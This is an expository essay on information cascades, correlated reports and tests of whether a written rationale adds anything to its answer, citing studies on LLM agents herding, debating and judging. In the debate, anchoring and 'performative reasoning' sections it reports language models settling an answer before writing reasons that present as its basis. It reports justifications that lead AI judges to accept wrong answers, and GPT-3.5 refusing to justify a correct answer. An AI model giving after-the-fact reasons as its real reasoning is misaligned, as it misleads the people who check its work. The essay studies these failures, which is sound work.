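A reader who doesn't know whether the appraisers heard one another can treat unanimity as evidence that they did. Ten independent appraisers who are each right 70% of the time all name the same box in less than 3% of auctions, while appraisers who speak in turn do so in 58%. If both arrangements seemed equally likely beforehand, ten matching answers make it about 20 to 1 that the appraisers heard one another, and the chance of B is only 85.2%. Ten identical pages would also suggest copying, but the reader doesn't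 have that clue when the arguments differ.

The reader who counted ten inspections will also respond too little to new evidence. Suppose an eleventh appraiser publishes an inspection that favored A. The chance of B should drop from 84.5% to 70%, but this reader lowers it only from 99.98% to 99.95%. At 70%, the next appraiser's own inspection can again affect what that appraiser announces.

### Rationales that disclose what each agent saw

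Cleo could have more usefully written, "Box B, because Ada and Ben both named it, but my own inspection favored A." Her answer is the same, but this rationale lowers a listener's estimate for B from 84.5% to 70%. Dan then knows of two inspections that favored B and two, including his own, that favored A, so he goes by his own and names A, and no cascade starts. The last column of the table shows that the group eventually settles on A, the box that the evidence favors.

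The useful part of Cleo's rationale counts against her own answer. Someone who starts from "box B" and collects reasons for it would probably leave that part out. Rationales written from the answer therefore tend to omit the information that could stop a cascade.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that if people can see one another's evidence, the shared pool keeps growing and the group eventually settles on the right choice. But disclosure works only if listeners believe it. Bikhchandani and colleagues studied groups that see only actions partly because actions may be more credible than words.

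Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if all agents start with the same material, and none has private evidence that adds to it, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. The exchange may still help agents with limited computing power, as with the doctor and the X-ray.

Private evidence can help, but only if the agents mention it, pass it on and combine it correctly. Sometimes they need all of it. Suppose three agents each see one fair coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing two of the coins doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the third. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested an open language model on a task that split the clues among several agents, and their debates did worse than random guessing among the four options. The forecasting system of Li and colleagues, described earlier, shows that agents can do much better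 with split evidence.

### The effective number of reports

Most groups of reports are neither fully independent nor exact copies. A standard formula estimates how many independent reports they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reports and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If ρ is 0, knowing that one report is too high doesn't help predict whether another is, and n reports count as n. If ρ is 1, all the reports make the same error and together count as one. The correlation between errors matters, rather than the similarity between reports, because accurate reports will resemble one another anyway.

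The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each report's error has variance v, the average squared distance from its mean. If the errors are independent, the average of n reports has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports.

Bara separates two causes of correlation among agents that read the same document. The document itself may be wrong, which misleads every reader in the same way. Readers also make mistakes of their own, and agents built on one language model may make the same ones. If σ² is the variance of the document's error, ν² the variance of the reading errors, and γ the correlation between two agents' reading errors, then

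ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

Bara measured these quantities for one small model. The document accounted for about a third of the variance, so ρ would have been 0.33 if the agents' reading errors had been independent. But γ was 0.719, which raises ρ to 0.81. The table shows the effective number of reports for these and other values.

| Reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.33 | ρ = 0.81 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
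| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1 |

The effective number of independent reports cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between reports. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million reports provide no more evidence than ten independent ones.

The formula is exact only under conditions such as normally distributed errors, equal variances and the same correlation between every pair. The ten appraisers don't meet these conditions, because Ada's and Ben's inspections are independent and the later announcements are copies. For them, one can instead count the inspections that the announcements reveal. When copywriters produce rationales from one answer, ρ = 1, however many rationales there are.

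### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested what happens when someone ignores this correlation. A language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the model had to work out the total. The total implied by a memo typically differed from the company's true revenue by about 50, on an average of 500.

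For each of 300 companies, Bara collected up to 32 readings of a single memo. A naive method pooled the readings as if they were independent to produce a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one reading but only 26.3% of the time with 32.

The range became much narrower, but the estimate hardly improved. Averaging 32 readings cut the variance of the error only from about 9,200 to 7,500, because the model kept making the same mistakes. If the reading errors had been independent, the variance should have fallen from about 7,600 to 2,700.

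Correcting for the shared memo, but not for the repeated mistakes, gave ranges that contained the truth at least 85.0% of the time. When Bara also corrected for the correlation between reading errors, estimated from 100 other companies, the ranges contained the truth between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time for every number of readings. Bara tried this second correction only after seeing the first fall short, so its result is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

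Bara also kept the number of readings at 16 and varied the number of separate memos about each company. The naive ranges contained the truth 40.0% of the time with one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16, where the naive method did as well as the one that tracked the sources. All 16 readings came from the same model, but its mistakes depended mostly on the memo it was reading, so they tended to average out across memos. A bias that the model carried into every memo would not have averaged out.

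In this experiment on shared evidence, every agent read the memo, and both methods pooled only the agents' numbers and ignored their reasons. A second reading of the memo adds a little evidence because it can correct a slip in the first. Someone who writes a rationale from the first reader's number has no chance to correct anything. Anyone who pools 32 such rationales as independent findings should therefore expect to do no better than the naive method.

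### Copied news in the same words and in new ones

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, studied copying between news outlets, a common source of repeated reports. A text-matching program linked 18.9% of 200,000 sampled English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is higher because the sample left out many articles' near-copies.

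Four language models then judged claims about invented people, so they had no prior knowledge to use. Each model saw a claim in one or more reports, each from a different invented outlet. The table shows how often each model accepted false claims, with 80 claims per cell.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
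| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

With two extra copies of a report, the two smaller models accepted most of the lies. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so their acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1. For the two Gemini models, the rise in acceptance from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after a single report.

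The number of outlets also affected the smaller models. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Ten copies were less persuasive than three for both models, and Metales and colleagues did not find out why.

Rewording had no consistent effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted reworded reports clearly more often than identical ones, and it accepted every lie that came in three different wordings. For phi4 the difference was too small to be reliable, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate was already too high to increase further. Llama 3.2 accepted reworded reports less than half as often as identical ones.

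Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference is partly reasonable. Three reports in the same words almost certainly have one source, while three in different words might not, and this version of the prompt didn't include information about their sources. But rewording now takes almost no effort. When language models rewrote 200 articles, the program that had found the copied news didn't link any of the rewrites to their originals.

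Metales and colleagues had more success with a program that checks whether a later report adds names, places or numbers to an earlier one. It recognized 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of cases in which journalists had written different articles from the same source. The researchers then inserted claims into real articles and showed the judge only one report from each group of detected copies. When the copies of a lie were rewrites, phi4's acceptance of the lie fell from 67% to 14%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of lies fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept those.

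These results all concern copied claims, and none of the reports included an argument for its claim. The rewording result is the closest to a test of new rationales for a copied answer. It suggests that variety can make copies more convincing to some readers, though not necessarily to every model.

### Herds that see only a count

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment without the reports. Agents chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents had no information about one another. In other groups, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had already received, and in half of these the most popular songs were listed first. The researchers ran 17 such groups for each of 13 language models.

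The counts shifted every model's recommendations away from what its agents chose independently. In nearly all the models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The researchers compared the results with the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people downloaded unknown songs and some could see download counts. By their measure, the models departed from independent choices about nine times as far as people did when people saw counts in a random order, and four times as far as people did when popular songs came first.

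People also tended to recover. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab groups that saw counts, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. The models showed no consistent recovery, but people heard real recordings while the models read lyrics, so part of the difference may come from the task. More capable models strayed less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs came first. Newer models may therefore herd less, at least on a task this simple.

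The agents here had their own evidence, since they read the lyrics before recommending anything. But each agent read only four songs, and the counts influenced which four, so a song with no early support might never be read. Some evidence therefore never gets gathered, whereas in the appraisers' cascade people gather evidence that then goes unused.

No agent saw another's reasons, so the experiment did not test how rationales affect herding. Rationales might help reveal it, though. The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its choices mentioned popularity in every log, so a reader would have known that the recommendation was based partly on what others had chosen.

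More contact among agents doesn't necessarily make a group less accurate. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. Agents connected to more of the others agreed sooner, and Han and colleagues warn that such groups can become confidently wrong. But in the setting that usually worked best, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79% when each agent had two neighbors and 85% when it had six. The standard errors were as large as nine points, so the gain could be chance, but average accuracy showed no sign of falling.

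### Debates that end with one vote

Agents do exchange reasons in a debate. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model answer a question separately, read one another's responses, and answer again. In a comparison condition, the copies reconsidered the same number of times without seeing the others' responses. The researchers tested three small open models this way.

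The study then applied the formula for the effective number of reports to whether each copy was right. After twelve rounds of debate on questions where the copies had first disagreed, three copies counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. The correlation ρ was at least 0.9 with debate and about 0.2 to 0.4 without it.

When the effective number is low, a reader should treat the final agreement as one answer and judge it by how often such debates get the answer right. A low number doesn't mean that the debate produced a bad answer, since three agents that pooled their evidence perfectly would also end up right or wrong together.

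After three rounds of debate, accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than a majority vote on the first answers for two of the models, and the third model's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. When two copies had agreed at the start and the debate ended unanimously, the copies settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. All the copies gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than when they worked alone.

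Batra and colleagues also looked at when the copies changed their answers. They interrupted each copy after it had read the others' responses but before it had written any reasoning, and made it answer immediately. Except for the last row, the table covers only cases in which the copy went on to change its answer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer already in place before the reasoning, in debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
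| New answer already in place before the reasoning, working alone | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Extra unanimous wrong answers in debate, in percentage points | 3.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

In about half or more of these changes, then, the copy had its answer before it wrote its reasons. This comes closest, of the group experiments described here, to testing answer-conditioned rationales. It isn't a pure test, because each copy had also read the question and the others' arguments and could draw on both. Some early answers may also match the final ones by luck. The lower rates for copies working alone give a rough idea of how often an early answer matches without debate.

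The other copies' reasoning accounted for 69% of their influence for Qwen and 60% for Gemma, and their bare answers accounted for the rest. But Batra and colleagues measured this in the first round of debate, when the messages came from copies that had answered separately. They did not measure how persuasive a copy's reasons are once it has adopted another copy's answer.

The experiment by Hao and colleagues fills part of that gap. In it, wrong answers spread further when they came with arguments that a model wrote on request than when they were given alone. Together, the two studies make it likely that followers who write new reasons for an answer spread it further than followers who only repeat it. A direct test would pass an answer down a line of agents, with and without new rationales, and compare how many adopt it.

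A group can avoid much of this by voting before its members read one another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed 14 comparisons from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, in which five agents first answered separately and then debated. A single agent was right 67.0% of the time on average. The debates reached 71.5%, and a majority vote on the agents' original answers reached 74.7%.

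## How to test whether a rationale adds anything to its answer

The proof that the copywriter's paragraph adds nothing depends on the copywriter having known only the answer. Readers seldom know what a writer knew, and they can't always work it out from the text. Bara proves the second point for two reports that agree.

As explained earlier, the right estimate is higher if the reports come from separate inspections than if one copies the other. For reports that are each right 70% of the time, it is about 84.5% in the first situation and 70% in the second. If each report is right with probability p, any single estimate must be off in one of the two situations by at least

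δ(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²])

or 7.2 percentage points for p = 0.7. Picking an estimate at random doesn't lower this limit on average. Learning how reliable the reports are doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the reader knows p.

A single answer with a single rationale raises the same problem. Suppose a page reads "Box B. The light was excellent." If the appraiser honestly reported the light, box B has a 90% chance of holding the diamond. If a copywriter adds the remark about the light to every page because it sounds reassuring, the chance is 75%.

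A bidder who knows that appraisers and copywriters each write half of all pages can make a better guess. Appraisers report excellent light on half their days and copywriters report it every day, so two thirds of the pages that report it come from copywriters. The right estimate is then 80%. This estimate is correct on average, but it is too low for every appraiser's page and too high for every copywriter's.

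Clues in the text can improve a guess about its origin, but they can also mislead. Bara tried a program that compared the rationales in a set of reports, grouped similar ones and treated each group as one source. Changing how similar the reports looked moved the average number of groups by 1.43, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources moved it by only 0.04, too little to distinguish from zero.

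A proper test therefore needs either access to the writer, who can write again under different conditions, or a set of cases with known answers.

### The swap test

In a swap test, one writer defends both answers, and a reader who doesn't know the truth tries to pick the true one.

1. Collect questions that have two possible answers and a known truth.
2. Ask the writer for a rationale for each answer, in separate sessions, without revealing which answer anyone chose.
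3. Show the reader both rationales in random order and record the reader's pick.
4. Give similar readers the questions without rationales, to find out how often they are right on their own.

The copywriter would write the same two pages whichever box held the diamond, so a reader with no other knowledge would pick the right box half the time. If readers reliably do better with rationales than without them, the rationales either contain information about the right answer or help readers use what they already know.

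Small tests settle very little. Suppose readers pick correctly in 54 cases out of 100. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 64%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. At the upper end, a pick that is right 64% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 64/36, or about 1.8. If such a pick agreed with an answer that was 75% likely to be right, and its errors were unrelated to the answer's, it would raise that probability to 84%. The rationales could therefore contain no information or a useful amount. A tester would need about 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 54%.

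A high score can also be misleading if the writer knows the original answer. Suppose the copywriter knows which box the appraiser named and writes the page for that box more carefully, and readers choose the more careful page 80% of the time. If the appraiser is right in 75 of 100 auctions, readers pick correctly in 60 of those and in 5 of the other 25. That makes 65 correct picks, well above chance, but the readers have learned only which box the appraiser named.

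The tester can catch this by separating the cases where the original answer was right from those where it was wrong. In this example, readers choose the appraiser's box 80% of the time in both groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pages add nothing to the answer. The check is still necessary when the writer isn't told the original answer, because a language model that defends its own earlier choice may favor the same side again.

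Some models refuse to defend one of the answers. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, asked several models to explain why the Great Wall of China could connect two baseball teams, the Dodgers and the White Sox. The answer is correct, since the wall is much longer than the distance from Los Angeles to Chicago. But GPT-3.5 replied that no rationale was possible because the answer was inaccurate. In a swap test, that reply would have pushed the reader toward the wrong answer. A tester should count refusals separately, because they show which answer the model treats as correct, and a rationale it did supply wouldn't include that information.

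A writer may also drift toward the truth while supposedly arguing against it. Carro and colleagues ran debates that come close to a swap test, because one model argued for both answers. They worried that a model trained to be truthful might make both debaters say much the same thing in different words, so they required each debater to stick to a broader position, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. They also ran every debate in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or last speaker.

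Even a well-run swap test measures how someone writes when told which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, warn that forcing a model to defend an answer it would reject can make one-sided advice look artificially weak. Outside such a test, a writer who defends a wrong answer usually believes it, and may argue for it more convincingly.

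### The evidence-change test

A tester can also keep the answer fixed and change the evidence. Suppose the tester prepares two versions of the appraiser's file that differ only in the notes on the light, and gives a writer each version with the same answer, "box B". The tester requests twenty rationales for each version, because a writer's wording usually varies even when the file stays the same. Someone who hasn't seen the files then guesses which version each rationale came from. If the guesses are no better than chance, this person has found no sign that the notes on the light affected the rationales.

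If no change in the evidence affects the rationale, and the writer has no other source of information about the truth, the rationale adds nothing to the answer. Writing e for one possible state of the evidence, the proof is

P(R | T, A) = Σₑ P(R | A, e) × P(e | T, A) = P(R | A) × Σₑ P(e | T, A) = P(R | A)

The first step holds because, if the writer has no other source, the rationale can depend on the truth only through the answer and the evidence. For the next step, if the test shows that changing e makes no difference to the rationale, P(R | A, e) equals P(R | A) and can move outside the sum. The probabilities left inside add up to 1, so the rationale's distribution given the answer doesn't depend on the truth, and I(T;R|A) = 0.

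In practice, a rationale may change slightly when the evidence changes but the answer stays the same. If the writer has no source other than the evidence, the information that the rationale adds about the truth for a reader who has the answer, I(T;R|A), is at most the information it adds about the evidence, I(E;R|A). A rationale that barely changes with the evidence can therefore add very little information about the truth.

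But a rationale that changes a lot when the evidence changes may not tell the reader much either. If the writer always states whether the light was good or poor, the rationale gives a full bit of information about the evidence, because the two are equally common, but only 0.091 bits about the diamond. If the file also included the color of the tablecloth, and the writer always repeated it, changing the color would alter the rationale just as much without revealing anything about the diamond.

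The test has several other weaknesses:

- The proof requires that no possible change in the evidence affects the rationale, while a tester can try only a few. A writer who ignores the light may still mention the stamp.
- A language model may know the case from its training. It could then write the same informative rationale from both files, and the test would miss it. Bara's invented companies are one way to reduce this risk.
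- If the new evidence clearly favors box A, the writer may object to defending box B, which would not happen in ordinary use. Changes that leave the answer believable are safer.
- If the writer also chooses the answer, new evidence may change it. The tester should then compare only rationales that ended up defending the same answer.

Some researchers instead look inside a model to find when it settles on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a 2026 study of nine models, found that the models often kept writing out reasoning after that point. But this later text may still include the evidence that led to the answer, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the text adds anything.

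### The prediction test

A prediction test requires only a set of questions, answers and rationales, and a record of which answers were right, so it can be run without access to the writer.

1. Divide the cases into two sets, keeping similar questions together.
2. On one set, train a program to estimate the chance that an answer is right from the question and the answer. Train another that also sees the rationale.
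3. On the other set, calculate each program's *log loss*, the same logarithmic penalty as in the forecasting game described earlier.
4. Subtract the loss with the rationale from the loss without it.

If X is the question, C is whether the answer was right, and q₁ and q₂ are the two programs' probabilities for what turned out to be the case, then

gain = average of [log₂ q₂(C | X, A, R) − log₂ q₁(C | X, A)]

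When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who knows which answer was given and whether it was right also knows the correct answer. In that case, the gain estimates how many bits of information the rationale adds for a reader with the program's abilities.

In the auction example, the appraiser's notes would give the gain of 0.091 bits calculated earlier. The gain varies so much between auctions that a sample of 100 would typically give a 95% interval from about zero to 0.19 bits. The gain from the copywriter's paragraphs would be zero or slightly negative. It could be negative because a program can always find accidental patterns in the wording of its training cases, and these patterns fail on new cases.

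If q₁ is accurate, the gain cannot exceed I(T;R|A) on average, because no program can do better than the true probabilities. A poor q₁ can make a useless rationale look informative. Suppose answers are right 75% of the time, but the program without rationales assigns them a 60% chance of being right, while the program with rationales has learned to assign 75%. The measured gain is 0.07 bits, even though the rationales contributed nothing.

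Both programs also need the question as input. Suppose a model is better at algebra than at geometry. A rationale full of equations then suggests that the question was about algebra and that the answer is probably right. This would be new information to a program given only the answer, but a reader who has the question already knows the subject.

*CoRA* (2026) tried to predict which answers were right from surface features of the models' written reasoning. On medical and elementary science questions, many of the scores fell between 0.50 and 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prediction was easier in mathematics, where one model's score was 0.592 after ordinary training and 0.741 after training meant to bring its confidence into line with its reasoning. But a program that uses only surface features may miss a valid argument. The scores also don't show how well the same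 program would have done with the answer alone, so they don't measure what the reasoning added.

### When people or models do the predicting

People or language models can replace the trained programs, but their verdicts require some care. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge 180 answers to questions about images, including charts and medical scans. The judges could see the images. GPT-5.4 mini produced the answers, 96 of which were wrong, and wrote an ordinary justification for each of the 180.

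| | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer with a justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |

The judges caught fewer errors when they saw the justifications, but they also rejected fewer right answers. Cai and colleagues separated a judge's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, written d′, from the judge's reluctance to accept answers in general, written c:

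d′ = z(rejection rate for wrong answers) − z(rejection rate for right answers)

c = ½ [z(rejection rate for wrong answers) + z(rejection rate for right answers)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The average rates in the table give a d′ of 0.54 for the answer alone and 0.61 with a justification, while c falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Averaging judge by judge, Cai and colleagues found a clear drop in c but no clear change in d′. The justifications made the judges more willing to accept answers without clearly helping them tell which were right.

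The content of the explanations did affect the judges. Generic text that didn't support the answer made them slightly less likely to accept the answer, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges less likely to accept it. A relevant explanation can therefore influence a judge strongly even if it doesn't improve the judge's ability to spot errors.

Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so it would have hidden most of this. Acceptance rates alone are misleading too, because a judge that accepts almost everything may still be informative when it rejects an answer. To allow for a judge's leniency, a tester can use past cases to estimate how often each kind of verdict is right, then calculate the log loss from those probabilities.

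Elasky and colleagues made a similar comparison on programming and logic problems and found that judges became more likely to endorse an answer after its author defended it, whether or not the answer was right. They then added a second model that could agree or disagree with the answer. In three of five pairings of models, this reduced the judges' endorsements of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. This benefit depends on the critic recognizing right answers better than the judge does. In the three pairings, the judge also checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A critic that is free to disagree gives a second opinion, so its contribution shouldn't count toward what the original defense added.

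### REV and RORA

Researchers have also published scores for rationales that are easy to mistake for measures of I(T;R|A). One is *REV*, the 2022 score described earlier. It uses two trained models to predict y, the answer that a rationale defends. One model, g′, sees only the vacuous rationale b, and the other, g, also sees the real rationale r:

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The score is positive if the rationale makes y easier to predict, even if y is wrong. In the paper's comparison of two language models, the score depended little on accuracy. GPT-3 answered 77% of common-sense questions correctly, and its rationales had an average score of 0.92. LaMDA answered 59% correctly, but its rationales averaged 0.99. For each model, the scores for right and wrong answers had similar distributions.

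Rationales written from the answer also score well on REV. On one set of questions, a model that had received the correct answers wrote rationales that averaged 0.78, close to the 0.79 for human rationales. On another set, where the human rationales were known to be poor, the model's averaged 0.41, compared with 0.24 for the human ones. The paper says that REV does not measure whether a rationale's claims are true and recommends using it alongside accuracy.

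Jiang and colleagues pointed out another problem, which is that a rationale can earn a high REV score just by giving away the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence "The answer is True" or its opposite scored 0.147 on average. Relevant facts that people had collected scored −0.038. RORA, the replacement they proposed in 2024, tries to measure only what remains after removing such giveaways:

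RORA = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R without R_L)

Here Y is the answer, X is the question, R_L is the part of the rationale that reveals the answer, and H_V is the uncertainty of a reader with limited abilities, as in usable information. To calculate the score, a small model first finds the words that reveal the answer, and another model rewrites them as if the answer were different. A third learns to predict the answer using only what stays reliable across both versions.

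| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

RORA gives the facts nearly the same score whether or not the answer comes after them, as Jiang and colleagues intended. Its scores also correlated better with human ratings of how informative the rationales were (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). But the raters had instructions to ignore whether the answers were right, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA doesn't directly address factual accuracy.

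These questions also show that RORA doesn't measure I(T;R|A), the information about the truth that a rationale adds to its answer. Every rationale in the table defends the correct answer. A reader who knows this and has heard the answer already knows the truth, so no rationale can reduce their uncertainty, and I(T;R|A) is zero. The relevant facts still score 0.115, because RORA measures how much they would help someone who knew the question but had not heard the answer. That is a sensible way to judge whether an explanation is informative.

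The same is true of *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025), which calculates how much reasoning reveals about the correct answer beyond the question. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) gives another reason to be careful with scores based on usable information. Across seven sets of questions, these scores correlated at 0.895 with the average length of the rationales. Harder problems may need longer explanations, but comparisons of short and long rationales should still account for the correlation with length.

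### Anchoring

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a rationale depends on its answer, a dependence they call *anchoring*. They studied models that see a question Q and a finished answer A and write reasoning R to connect them. Developers use such reasoning to train other models, which must later reason without seeing the answer. The study uses three measures of anchoring.

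*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning. It leaves out words from the question and gives rare words more weight:

lexical = Σ idf(w) × min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) × tf_A(w)

Here tf_R(w) and tf_A(w) count how often a word w appears in the reasoning and the answer, and idf(w) is larger for rarer words.

*Trajectory anchoring* is how much easier the next word of the reasoning is to predict for a model that can see the answer:

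trajectory = average of [H(next word | Q, reasoning so far) − H(next word | Q, A, reasoning so far)]

The average should cover every token, but to save computation, Peng and colleagues sampled five points in each text.

*Probabilistic anchoring* works in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer:

probabilistic = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)]

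where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer. The result is the fraction of the model's surprise at the answer that the reasoning removes, with negative values counted as zero.

Peng and colleagues compared four ways of asking for the reasoning. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100 and set the bottom of each scale using reasoning that a model wrote without seeing the answer.

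| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline the steps in general terms first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words, but made its word-by-word choices depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of one. The model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

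The increase may also be specific to the model. The forceful instruction raised trajectory anchoring by 10.9% on the main model but by only 1.6% on another. An earlier measure also seemed to show that hiding the answer increased dependence on it, but that pattern mostly disappeared when Peng and colleagues recalculated the scores, and they stopped using the measure. There is stronger evidence that hiding the answer fails to remove the dependence than that it makes the dependence worse.

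Anchoring is reasonable to measure when the goal is to train a model that won't see the answer. In the same study, one model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on ordinary answer-conditioned reasoning, but only to 44.2 with the best version of the outlining method. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the loss to too little competition-level mathematics in the training data.

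Four short rationales for the appraiser's answer show that anchoring doesn't measure what a rationale adds about the truth. The amounts in the last column are averages over days with good and poor light.

| Rationale after "box B" | Does it reveal the answer? | What it adds about the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| The copywriter's praise of box B | Yes | 0 bits |
| A remark about the weather outside | No | 0 bits |
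| An honest report of the light | No | 0.091 bits |
| Praise of box B and an honest report of the light | Yes | 0.091 bits |

The light is equally likely to be good whichever box the appraiser names, so an honest report of it doesn't help predict the answer. The report would score near zero on all three anchoring measures, like the remark about the weather.

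## Ways of reading that stop the double count

The tests in the previous section require a cooperative writer or a file of past cases. Most readers have only an answer, a page of reasons and a decision to make. Several habits can keep these readers from counting the answer twice. Each corrects a different part of the error, and some can do more harm than good.

### Going by the answerer's record

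The simplest habit is to ask how often answers like this one have been right. The appraiser's answers have been right 75% of the time, so the bidder stays at 75% and, unless something in the page can be checked, gives it no weight as a second report. This works even if nobody knows who wrote the page, as long as the past answers came with similar pages, because 75% is then the success rate for answers accompanied by such pages.

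People do respond to a model's track record. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people saw for themselves both affected how far they trusted its predictions about speed dating. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched people build up such records unaided in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players chose AI teammates known only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". At the in-person tournament, teams' preferences tracked the points each AI won fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.76). Over the rounds, teams also got better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. The AIs' own confidence scores were a poor substitute for a track record, since teams were right only 52% of the time when they relied on them.

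A verbal verdict is harder to use than a number. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) concludes that people who hear "more likely" from an opaque program may not treat it as a signal with a known likelihood ratio.

A record can also mislead if the old cases differ from the new one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later cases, would get its first ten answers right less than 3% of the time. The radiologists therefore had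 some reason to trust it, but the experimenters had chosen the first ten cases differently from the rest.

### Checking claims without relying on the author

Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that someone who always defers to an answerer with a good record can never do better than that answerer. To do better, the reader needs information about the particular answer. A rationale can provide it if the reader can confirm what it says, because the reader then relies on the stamp or the multiplication instead of the writer's word.

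Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify. Suppose a program reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This check works equally well whether the program used the path to find its answer or drew it afterwards.

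If the maze has three exits and the program says which is nearest, the same drawing isn't enough to check the answer, because the reader can't compare the path with routes to the other two. A bad drawing also doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, no explanation can make the answer checkable today.

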